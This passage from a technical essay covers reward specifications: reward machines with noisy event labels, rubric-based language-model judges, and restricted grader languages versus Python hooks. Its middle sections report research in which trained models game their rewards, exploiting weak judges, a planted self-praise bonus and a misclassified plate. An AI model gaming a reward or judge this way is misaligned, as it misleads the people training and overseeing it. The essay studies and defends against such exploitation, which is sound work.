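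The calculation leaves out silent transitions. The doubling machine uses only silent transitions, so it could run a long program during a single move of the agent, and its counters could exceed any limit based on episode length. Varricchione and colleagues include silent transitions in their limit on stack height, but they assume that only a fixed number of them can add symbols between two events. A designer who wants a guarantee has to enforce such a limit, either by forbidding silent loops or by counting steps as Ethereum does.

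The answers hold only for the chosen length. In one of Varricchione and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on four deliveries learned to complete eight. A designer who had checked the reward machine only for episodes long enough for four deliveries would have to unfold it further and check it again.

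## Reward specifications that call classifiers or language-model judges

All the answers in the previous section assume that the labelling function reports the right events. On a simulated grid, it can look up the agent's coordinates, but in a real kitchen somebody has to train a classifier, a model that learns from examples to answer questions such as "is the cup on the table?"

The labelling function then plays the same part as the `score` hook in the refund rule. The reward machine still has finitely many states, so a checker can prove what follows from the events, but not that the events are right:

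| Claim about the coffee task | Can a tool prove it? |
|---|---|
| The total reward is never more than 1 | yes |
| The machine pays only if the label *coffee* came before the label *office* | yes |
| Two versions of the machine pay the same for the same labels | yes |
| The agent was carrying coffee when the machine paid | no |
| The agent was in the office when the machine paid | no |

More computing power wouldn't settle the last two claims, because checking them requires a definition of which images show a cup on a table, and the classifier is used for lack of one. A tool could in principle compute the classifier's answer for every possible camera image, since there are finitely many, but without that definition it couldn't check whether the answers were correct.

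Wrong labels can also make the right reward impossible to express. If the classifier labels both the office and the storeroom *office*, an episode that ends in the office can produce the same labels as one that ends in the storeroom. No reward machine can then reward only the first, however many states, counters or stacks it has. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives a coffee example in which no machine fits the true reward when the labels are wrong.

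### One false event in a thousand steps

If a classifier falsely reports a cup on the table in 0.1% of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. One false report may be enough to end the task and trigger the reward.

| False reports per step | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
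| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% |

Real errors are rarely independent. A classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, so its errors recur in particular situations. Such errors are much worse than independent ones for an agent in training, though they can help when an agent moves at random, because they are then concentrated in a few episodes and the rest are free of errors.

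Suppose one camera view in 1,000 shows a white plate that the classifier mistakes for a cup. The agent can reach this view in 5 moves, while fetching a real cup takes 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95 after 5 moves and 0.61 after 50, so training favours the plate. The trained agent goes to the plate in every episode, and every reward it receives is false. The classifier would still score 99.9% on the original test images.

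### Keeping track of doubt

A labelling function can report a probability for each event instead of a yes or no. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, it fires on 198 of the 200 visits to coffee machines, but also on 106 of the 10,600 visits to other squares. When it fires, the agent has found coffee only 65% of the time (198/304).

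The agent then keeps a probability for each machine state, here 65% for "has coffee" and 35% for "no coffee yet". The reward at each step is the increase in the probability that the task has succeeded, minus any increase in the probability that it has failed. If the agent is now certain that it has entered the office, it receives about 0.65.

Prob-IRM learns the reward machine as well as the policy. It draws several possible event histories from the probabilities, gives more weight to the more likely ones, and searches for a small machine that explains histories that make up most of the total weight. The search can leave an unlikely history unexplained, so a single sensor error doesn't force a change to the machine.

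In the main grid experiments, Parac and colleagues made the sensor for the first required event unreliable, so that a detection was correct 90% or 80% of the time. Agents using Prob-IRM still learned both the coffee delivery task and the task of delivering coffee and mail. An older method that assumes every label is correct did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

At 80% detection accuracy, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Error-free records of success become exponentially rarer as the task grows. At that accuracy, three detections in a row are right 51% of the time, and five only 33%.

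Agents can do badly even with a correct machine if the labels are poor. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with the correct, handwritten machine did worse than agents with a learned one. False coffee and office labels added a little to the estimated chance of success at every step, until the episode ended too early. This error built up more slowly with the learned machine. In another test, classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the artificial sensors. Agents did not reach the best possible performance with either machine, and they did only slightly better with the correct one than with the learned one.

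Prob-IRM also counts the same evidence more than once. If the agent pushes against a wall and stays where the sensor fired, it receives the same label again, and the belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%. The reward at the office rises with that belief, so two wasted moves can increase it by almost half. Parac and colleagues saw little effect of this in their experiments. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) has the agent infer the machine's true state. One of its methods trains a network to recognise repeated evidence, but needs perfect labels during training.

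Prob-IRM also relies on a trustworthy signal, since it assumes that somebody, such as a human supervisor, correctly reports whether each episode succeeded. That assumption is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory, but it doesn't cover the harder case of the white plate, where nobody checks the classifier.

### Learning what the labels mean

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) first train a labelling function on a fixed set of correctly labelled recordings. A user can then write any reward machine over those labels, and the agent computes its own rewards from the labelling function's output, so no supervisor is needed during reinforcement learning.

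They tested this on a grid of coloured shapes and on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. In each robot recording, the arm handled at most one box. The comparison method learned to predict the reward for each whole task directly from the same recordings. Li and colleagues scored the finished agents with the true labels, which the agents never saw:

| Task | Best single recording | Learned labels plus reward machine, average | Learned whole-task reward, average |
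|---|---|---|---|
| visit red, green and blue triangles in order, repeatedly | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

On the robot tasks, the agent with the whole-task model earned a high reward according to that model but almost no true reward. The reward machine helped because it left less to learn. Many recordings show an open drawer or a lifted box, but few or none show a whole task.

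The result may not carry over to vaguer events. Li and colleagues labeled their recordings with a short program that could determine exactly whether a drawer was open. They acknowledge that ambiguity in the basic events could still lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the designer wanted.

*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) removes the need for labelled recordings. The user supplies the machine, and a neural network gives each event a probability. Write *q* for the current probabilities of the machine's states, *p_j* for the probability of event *j*, and *T_j* for the table of moves on that event. The new state probabilities are then

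*q′* = Σ_*j* *p_j* (*q* *T_j*)

If the agent has no coffee and the network gives *coffee* a probability of 0.7, the formula assigns 0.7 to "has coffee" and 0.3 to "no coffee yet". The formula uses only multiplication and addition, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change to the network would affect the predicted rewards. The procedure adjusts the network until the predictions match the rewards the agent received. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses the technique across many tasks and notes that it works less well when rewards are rare.

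In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the reward machine as well. Their agents generally outperformed agents with recurrent neural networks, on both map coordinates and images, although the experiments assumed that the number of different events was known.

These learned events have no guaranteed meaning, because the network only has to predict rewards. Parac and colleagues describe a building where the agent can reach the office only through the coffee room, so a machine that doesn't check for coffee still predicts every reward correctly. A checker can prove properties of this machine, but if somebody opens a second door to the office, the machine will reward an agent that arrives without coffee.

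### How a rubric becomes a number

Designers who train language models often want to reward qualities that no sensor detects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, sort rewards into three groups: models trained on preference data, exact rules such as whether a program passes its tests, and judges, which are language models prompted to score another model's output. Designers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question.

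Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w_k*, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides whether the criterion holds, which sets *g_k* to 1 or 0. The reward is

*R* = (Σ_{*w_k*>0} *w_k* *g_k* + Σ_{*w_k*<0} |*w_k*| (1 − *g_k*)) / Σ |*w_k*|

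Suppose a patient describes a severe headache, and the model's answer recommends going to hospital and mentions fever:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| tells the patient to go to hospital now | 5 | yes | 5 |
| names fever and a stiff neck as warning signs | 3 | no | 0 |
| gives a dose without asking about allergies | −2 | no | 2 |

The reward is 7/10 = 0.7. If the judge overlooks the missing stiff neck, it is 1.0.

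A rubric is a very restricted language, since it can only add up weighted yes-or-no answers. A tool can prove that this rubric never gives a score above 0.5 when the judge rejects the first criterion. It can also flag the odd result that a blank answer scores 0.2 for not recommending a dose. But it can't prove that the judge will detect when an answer fails to mention a stiff neck.

Training on rubrics can work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on HealthBench's health questions and rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, but its score on a general writing test fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

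### Models that learned to satisfy the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of a rise in rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers. Three more capable models from different companies that were not used in training regraded the answers.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three outside graders rejected:

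| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the outside graders before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise under the weak judge could occur without exploitation, because once a model runs out of real improvements, a larger share of its new credits will be chance errors by the judge. But chance errors alone don't explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the outside graders' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

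A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every weight in these rubrics was positive, so a false statement didn't lower the score unless some criterion required its absence. Even if every label were correct, the specification would still reward the wrong answers.

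Wang and colleagues built a judge with a known weakness to see when a model found it. One judge graded the answer normally. Another checked only for a chosen feature, such as praise of the answer itself, and added 0.5 to the reward when it detected one. A mediocre answer graded 0.4 could therefore receive a reward of 0.9 if it contained self-praise, more than a good answer graded 0.8 without it.

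The experiments covered four features on two sets of questions. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the feature, after between 68 and 478 training steps. On HealthBench, the model rewarded for self-praise fell to 36.1, well below its score before training. Models rewarded for certain words or for blessings ended at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above where they had started but below the 47.4 from ordinary training.

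Models began exploiting a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following questions, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began only at step 478. This makes early detection difficult because the feature a model exploits first may look like a sign of quality.

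The bonus of 0.5 is large, and a real judge's biases are probably smaller and harder to isolate. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how exploitation develops, but not of how often it happens with real judges.

### The case for judges

Many goals, such as politeness, have no exact definition. A designer could write a rule that requires the word "please" and forbids a list of insults. A tool could analyze this rule completely, but a model could still satisfy it with "Please stop wasting my time," which a language-model judge would probably reject. Exact rules for code have a similar weakness, since a program can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected outputs.

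For goals like politeness, people's opinions are also the only standard available, and people disagree. The outside graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study matched human graders about as well as humans match one another on comparable rubrics. Demanding proof that a label is right makes little sense when two careful people would label the same answer differently.

I would keep exact rules for anything they can measure directly and use judges for the rest. For example, a designer worried about padding can set the reward to zero for any answer over 300 words, regardless of the judge's score.

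### Making judges harder to exploit

A labelling function is calibrated if the labels it gives 65% confidence are correct 65% of the time. Calibration helps with ordinary noise, but it holds only for the situations in which someone measured it. The 65% for the coffee sensor assumes that the agent visits all squares equally often. If training leads the agent to a square without coffee where the sensor always fires, the true probability of coffee there is zero.

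Using a cut-off to turn probabilities into yes-or-no labels is no safer. Parac and colleagues' agents learned the coffee task with a cut-off of 0.7. A cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, because no detection had a probability above 0.8.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly credit 10% of bad answers, all three will credit only 0.1% of them if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all fail on the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is discouraging because the weak judge made nearly the same mix of errors as the strong one, though about seven times as many. Requiring unanimity also rejects more good answers. If three judges each miss 5% of good answers independently, a unanimity rule would reject 14%.

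Narrower questions address some of these shared errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer met only part of a criterion | 36.0% |
| The judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out | 34.6% |
| The answer was about the right topic but not the exact point | 29.4% |

A designer could split "names fever and a stiff neck" into two criteria, so that a judge can't pass both after finding only one. The judge missed one of several required elements in 32.9% of errors, so splitting could remove roughly that share at most. Splitting wouldn't address false statements that no criterion mentions, and a longer list of things to include may encourage padding.

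*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so a trick that fools the judge on one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. As scored by a stronger judge, answers improved by up to 3% on difficult health questions and 7% on research questions. These gains are modest, and a trick that works on every criterion, such as flattery, would presumably still raise the reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and a designer could combine the two methods.

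Audits against human grades can catch errors that all the judges share. They need few checks when exploitation is common. If 65% of new credits are wrong, a person who checks five at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. But if the false-positive rate is 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false positive.

The auditor also has to draw the sample from the current model's answers, because a judge that did well on the original model may do badly on the trained one. Mahmoud and colleagues offer an easy way to decide when to audit. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely the same model is to write those answers without it. In all four main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside graders' scores. Under the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its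 highest value when training ended, so it would not have shown when to audit.

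## Can a restricted reward language withstand the demand for general code?

A reward that uses exact rules for some qualities and a judge for others needs a language that can combine them. OpenAI has offered such a language since May 2025 as part of reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that adapts its models to a customer's task. The service samples several answers to each question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

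The customer writes the scoring rule in JSON, using components called graders. OpenAI's *Graders* describes five that work in training:

| Grader | How it scores an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| string check | tests whether one text equals or contains another | 0 or 1 |
| text similarity | measures how closely two texts match | 0 to 1 |
| score model | asks a language model, with a prompt from the customer | a number within a chosen range |
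| Python | runs a function that the customer wrote | a number |
| multigrader | combines other graders' results in a formula | a number |

The formula is a small restricted language. The Python function is an escape hatch, limited to 256 kB of code, 2 GB of memory and two minutes per run, with no network access.

### Half marks for a wrong email

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model has to produce a person's name and email address. Without the JSON punctuation, the specification is:

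```
name:    text similarity to the right name
email:   string check, equal to the right address
reward:  (name + email) / 2
```

If the email is wrong, `email` is 0 and `name` is at most 1, so the reward is at most 0.5. This proof uses only the ranges of the two graders, so it covers every answer the model could write.

One weakness is that a wrong email with a perfect name earns 0.5, the same as a right email with a name score of 0. The customer could instead write `email * (1 + name) / 2`, which gives 0 for a wrong email and at least 0.5 for a right one. But then a model that gets only the name right earns no credit, and OpenAI advises customers to use scores that rise gradually because they help the model learn which changes matter.

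Suppose the customer replaces the name comparison with a Python function that adds 1 for each part of the name that matches. For "Maria del Carmen Ruiz" it can return 4, so an answer with the wrong email earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The cap still applies only if something limits the function's result to between 0 and 1.

OpenAI doesn't promise to do this. It describes grades in general as running from 0 to 1 and clips a model grader's score to the chosen range, but it requires only that a Python function return a floating-point number. In its reference for programmers, also titled *Graders*, model graders have a `range` setting that defaults to 0 to 1, while Python graders and formulas have none. Microsoft offers the same kind of fine-tuning on its Azure cloud, and Lee (2025), in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning*, says only that a Python grader's score is "typically between 0 and 1".

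The customer can restore the cap without relying on either company:

```
(min(1, max(0, name)) + email) / 2
```

The formula now uses a number between 0 and 1 whatever the function returns, so a checker can once again prove the cap without reading the Python.

Errors need similar care. If a Python function crashes or returns something invalid, OpenAI records a grade of 0. This is safe when 0 is the worst possible grade. But suppose the reward is `quality - padding`, where `padding` is a Python function that counts sentences by their full stops and divides the number of repeated sentences by the total. An answer with no full stops makes the function divide by zero and crash. If the formula then uses the 0, the answer escapes the penalty, and training will favour answers without full stops. If the function scores concision instead, and the reward is `quality * concision`, a crash counts against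 the answer.

### A formula that no checker can analyse

The formula language has five arithmetic operators and eight functions, such as `min`, `sqrt` and `floor`, which rounds down. It has no loops, so every formula finishes after a fixed number of operations. OpenAI also forbids nesting one multigrader inside another, but this doesn't limit what a customer can express, because they can write the inner formula in brackets within the outer one.

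Even so, reachability is undecidable for these formulas if scores can be any real numbers from 0 to 1. This one takes two scores, *a* and *b*:

```
1 - min(1, abs(floor(1/a)^2 - 2*floor(1/b)^2 - 1))
```

As *a* shrinks from 1 towards 0, `floor(1/a)` takes every positive whole number as a value. The formula gives 1 when the whole numbers *x* and *y* obtained from the two scores satisfy *x*² = 2*y*² + 1, and 0 otherwise. For instance, scores of 0.3 and 0.4 give *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, which solve the equation. A customer could encode any other polynomial equation in the same way, so a checker that could always determine whether a formula can reach 1 would solve the problem that made numeric planning undecidable.

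Actual scores have limited precision, so the question is decidable in principle, and nobody is likely to write such a formula by accident. But customers have an ordinary reason to round down, because the language has no comparisons. A customer who wants to give credit only for a clarity score of at least 0.8 can write `floor(clarity / 0.8)`, which is 1 if the score qualifies and 0 otherwise.

Comparisons would serve this customer better than `floor` does, and they would also be safer because the language would be easier to check. If a formula contains only comparisons, the four basic operations, `min`, `max`, `abs` and `sqrt`, Alfred Tarski's method for arithmetic on real numbers can decide reachability and equivalence. The designers would also have to leave out `ceil`, `exp`, `log` and variable exponents. The method can be extremely slow with many variables, but reward formulas usually have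 few.

### Which features came first

OpenAI's public reinforcement fine-tuning product seems to have had an escape hatch, the Python grader, from the start, so it is probably not an example of expressiveness creep. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the launch to 7 May 2025 and records no addition of Python graders in the following months. The Python environment is dated 8 May, and a customer already welcomes the custom Python grader in the launch thread, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*. The trial programme that OpenAI announced in December 2024 may have used a smaller set of graders.

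The same customer then asked for a larger escape hatch, either network access or a grader that calls an outside address. The customer wanted to use deep-learning models running on a server as graders, but the function couldn't call the server. The 256 kB limit leaves room for fewer than 66,000 parameters at 32-bit precision, far too few for most such models. OpenAI answered that it would consider supporting graders outside its own systems in the future.

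Microsoft added its features in a more familiar order:

| Date | What Microsoft offered |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | string checks, text similarity and model scores, with formulas that could combine only the first two |
| 1 August 2025 | a preview of Python graders, for evaluating models |
| later | Python graders and less restricted formulas for training, and a preview of endpoint graders |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, the second from Lee's announcement and the third from Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. An endpoint grader sends the model's answer to an outside address and receives a score, as OpenAI's customer had requested. Microsoft recommends it to customers whose grader needs access to the right answers or isn't written in Python. Only selected customers can use the endpoint grader preview, and Microsoft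 hasn't published its interface.

This sequence resembles expressiveness creep, but it is weak evidence that customers outgrew the simpler graders. OpenAI's own service already had Python graders, so Microsoft may have needed a few more months to build a safe place to run the code. The endpoint grader is better evidence, since Microsoft says it is for tasks that the other types can't handle.

Microsoft also warns that model graders can give different scores to the same answer, and recommends Python to customers who need repeatable scores. In this respect an ordinary program is more predictable than a model grader, which reverses the usual worry about general code. But Python doesn't guarantee repeatable scores either. Blocking the network stops a function from reading outside data, but the function can still read the clock or pick random numbers, which Starlark and Jsonnet rule out.

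### Why OpenAI is withdrawing its graders

OpenAI is closing the services that use its graders. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and OpenAI's later update of it give the timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days can't start new training |
| 31 October 2026 | existing evaluations become read-only |
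| 30 November 2026 | graders for evaluation shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | the remaining customers can't start new training |

Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended before the last date. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, it works only with o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

OpenAI told developers by email that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions better, so "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and fewer customers need fine-tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money.

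None of this is a judgement on restricted reward languages. OpenAI is withdrawing Python graders together with string checks, and its stated reason applies equally to forms of fine-tuning that use no grader. Microsoft lists GPT-5, a newer model than o4-mini, for reinforcement fine-tuning with nearly the same graders, although customers need an invitation. The withdrawal does show that a specification in one company's format can lose its only interpreter. A Python function would need little editing after such a change, so customers have a practical reason to prefer it.

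### Rewards written as ordinary code

Teams that run their own training usually write rewards in Python without any restricted layer. TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face for training language models, accepts a function like this one:

```
def reward(completions, **kwargs):
    return [float(len(c.split()) <= 300) for c in completions]
```

A reward function can take a list of answers and return 1 for each answer of at most 300 words and 0 for each longer one. The training library runs the function without analysing it. The customer may combine several such functions, and each can load a judge model, query a database or run code the model wrote. Environments for robots and games work much the same way, since the program that simulates the world also calculates the reward.

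Sawers reports that Laurie Voss, who works at a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, thinks a few firms with their own machine-learning teams now do more reinforcement learning than ever, while everyone else has stopped training models and works on prompts, tools and tests. If Voss is right, people who can easily write Python will specify a growing share of rewards, and the customers who would benefit most from a simple JSON format will specify fewer.

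Language models write reward code too. Eureka, a research system from 2023, gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes several reward functions in Python, and the system trains an agent with each. It then gives the model the agents' results and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes improved versions.

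Eureka's search needs a separate measure of success to compare the agents it trains, so someone still has to define what counts as doing the task. This measure can be much simpler than the reward. For a robot that should run fast, it could be the distance covered, while the reward also has to guide an agent that can't yet stand. But the search tests reward code only by training agents with it, so if an agent scores well on the success measure without doing the task, the search will favor the reward function that trained it.

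### Two spellings of ethanol

The best argument for general code is that tasks differ in what counts as a right answer. Chemists can write ethanol as `CCO` or `OCC` in SMILES, a notation for molecules as text, but a string check accepts only the spelling in the answer key. Text similarity doesn't solve the problem. If the key is `CCO`, a measure that counts shared letters in order gives `OCC` the same score as `CCN`, which is a different molecule.

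A short Python function can check whether two texts describe the same molecule by converting both to a standard spelling and comparing the results. OpenAI installs RDKit, the chemistry package that does the conversion, alongside packages for biology, algebra and SQL. The criteria for treating two answers as the same differ by field. A restricted language could include a built-in comparison for molecules, but then biologists and database engineers would ask for theirs. No built-in function could decide in general whether two SQL queries are equivalent, so a grader has to approximate, for example by running both on test data.

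Even ordinary tasks create demand for general code. OpenAI gives an example in which half the reward depends on the name of the tool the model calls and half on the arguments. If the model writes `1` where the answer key has `1.0`, the string check rejects the arguments and the reward falls from 1 to 0.5. OpenAI suggests using text similarity or a model grader instead, which accept `1` but may also give credit for a wrong number. The restricted types therefore offer only checks that are too strict or too loose, whereas a few lines of Python could read both values as numbers and compare them exactly.

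A built-in comparison for numbers and JSON data would fix this case without Python. Java's maintainers took the same approach when they added standard replacements for common uses of `sun.misc.Unsafe`. It works for needs that many customers share, but less well for rarer ones, such as comparing molecules.

Python is also familiar, and programmers have good tools for testing it. A language model can turn a description of a reward into a Python function within seconds, so the difficulty of learning Python is no longer a reason to choose a simpler language. Other limits on a language's growth don't apply either. Bitcoin's developers need agreement from people all over the world to add an instruction, but Microsoft could add Python graders to its service on its own. A customer whose provider refuses to add them can move to a training library.

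OpenAI advises customers to check that the available graders suit their task before they begin. If the graders don't suit it, a customer who can't use Python would have to change the task, for example by asking for a molecule's name instead of its structure. The restricted language would then influence what people train models to do.

### What a checkable reward is worth

The benefits of restriction depend on the kind of training. When an agent takes many steps, a learning algorithm can use the structure of the reward, as it does with a reward machine's table. OpenAI does not describe its service as doing this. The service updates the model according to the final score of each answer, so a formula gives it no more information than a Python function that returns the same number. This argument therefore supports restricted languages for robots, games and perhaps long tasks with many tool calls,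 but not for grading single answers.

Review helps in both cases. Most programs receive inputs from people who want them to work, while a reward function receives answers from a model that training pushes towards higher scores. Suppose a Python grader has a flaw that gives full marks to one wrong answer in 10,000. A tester who tries 100 answers has a 1% chance of finding it. Training with 1,000 questions, 16 answers to each and five passes through the set produces 80,000 answers:

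| Who tries the answers | Number of answers | Chance of hitting the flaw at least once |
|---|---|---|
| a tester | 100 | 1% |
| a careful tester | 1,000 | 10% |
| the training run | 80,000 | 99.97% |

Once the model has hit the flaw, training makes similar answers more likely, so the error rate rises above one in 10,000. A proof that a wrong email never earns more than 0.5 covers all 80,000 answers and any the model might learn to write later. Ordinary testing can't give this assurance, however good the tester is.

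The proof only limits the damage if the name grader goes wrong, however. It doesn't show that the name is right.

This kind of review is more valuable when language models write the code quickly. An hour of review adds little time if a person takes a day to write a reward function, but it becomes the slowest part of the work when a model writes ten versions in a minute. A reviewer can't carefully read all ten, but a tool could check ten formulas against the same list of required properties in seconds.

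### Long specifications that nobody has to type

Language models also weaken one of the oldest reasons for expressiveness creep, which is that people tire of writing long specifications. A person would rather write the reward machine for the letter task with one counter than with 201 states, but a model can easily write out all 201.

The ordinary reward machine for delivering 20 boxes has more than a million states. At 20 tokens (word fragments) per state, a model would have to write about 21 million tokens, with many chances for a mistake. It would do better to write a short program that generates the table of states.

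Generating the reward machine with a program brings back general code, but at a point where it does little harm, as in Amazon's Cloud Development Kit. A training run uses a single reward machine, whereas a shared configuration template has to work for many inputs. A tool that checks the generated table therefore checks the whole specification except the labels. The generating program doesn't need to be elegant, and nobody needs to prove that it would finish on other inputs.

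Nobody can review a million states by reading them, so the reviewer has to state the required properties separately, such as "the total reward is never more than 1" or "no reward after the agent breaks a decoration", and let a tool check them. If the same model writes both the machine and the properties, it may repeat one misunderstanding in both, so a person should at least write or read the properties, which are usually short.

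A longer specification can replace loops and counters up to a limit, but it can't easily replace knowledge of a field. In the chemistry example, a model could list the spellings of ethanol, but larger molecules have many more, and the existing Python function is shorter and better tested.

### A small core with typed, logged hooks

A reasonable compromise puts specialised knowledge in hooks and keeps the rule that combines their results in a restricted language. The author declares what each hook may return and what happens if it fails. A reward for naming a molecule and explaining the choice might look like this:

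```
same_molecule:  Python, returns 0 or 1, counts as 0 on failure
clarity:        judge, returns 0 to 1, counts as 0 on failure
reward:         if words > 300 then 0
                else same_molecule * (0.7 + 0.3 * clarity)
```

If the service enforces these declarations, a checker can prove that an answer earns nothing if it exceeds 300 words or if `same_molecule` rejects its molecule, and that any other answer earns at least 0.7 even if the judge fails. A model that learns to exploit the judge can gain at most 0.3, and only on answers with an accepted molecule.

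A tool can also calculate the most that each hook can change the reward while everything else stays the same:

| Reward | Hook | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| a single Python grader from 0 to 1 | the Python function | 1.0 |
| `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation` | the judge of the explanation | 0.5 |
| the molecule reward above | the judge of clarity | 0.3 |
| the molecule reward above | the molecule comparison | 1.0 |

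The second row is OpenAI's worked example of reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model answers questions about a company's security policy. A string check compares the model's verdict (yes, no or needs review) with the right one, and a judge scores the explanation. The formula fits on one line, but the judge's prompt is several hundred words long and includes the whole policy. Most of the specification is in the hook, which controls only half the reward. A team could use such figures to decide where to spend its time, for instance by requiring tests for the molecule comparison and occasional audits for the clarity judge.

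Logs reveal problems that declared types can't. Suppose that 60% of the model's answers contain the right molecule, none is too long, and their average clarity score is 0.5. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. If clarity then rises to 1.0, the average reward rises to 0.60, although the model identifies no more molecules than before. With separate records of the two scores, a reviewer can see that only clarity has changed and knows to read some explanations. Someone who sees only the total might think that the model's chemistry had improved. For hooks that call an outside service, the log should also record the service's version and every reply, so that the team can later tell a change in the model from a change in the grader.

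Much of this already exists. OpenAI's tool for testing a grader returns the score of each part as well as the total, and has separate error flags for problems like a crashed Python function and a formula it can't parse. Lee explains that Microsoft's customers could once see evaluation results only after training had finished, so a badly chosen grader could waste a whole run. Microsoft now records answers and grades at intervals during training. The earlier version of its multigrader had a setting called `invalid_grade`, which presumably let the customer choose the score to assign when grading failed. The most useful feature still missing is a declared score range for Python graders, enforced by the service.

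The compromise restricts customers very little, because any program they could have used as a reward can still be a hook. This is also its main weakness, because a customer in a hurry can submit one Python grader that calculates everything, which both companies allow. The restricted formula then checks nothing, as with `approve if decide(x)` in the refund rule.

A reward language without hooks for general code seems unlikely to survive the demand for it, except where a learning algorithm uses the language's structure or the task needs only simple events. A restricted core with hooks has better prospects because the hooks can handle requests that the core can't. People are more likely to use the core properly if they notice the harm when they don't. Google adopted RE2 because a slow pattern could have stopped its own servers. A team that trains on a faulty reward is also harmed by its own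 mistake, but the first sign is a rising score, which looks like success.
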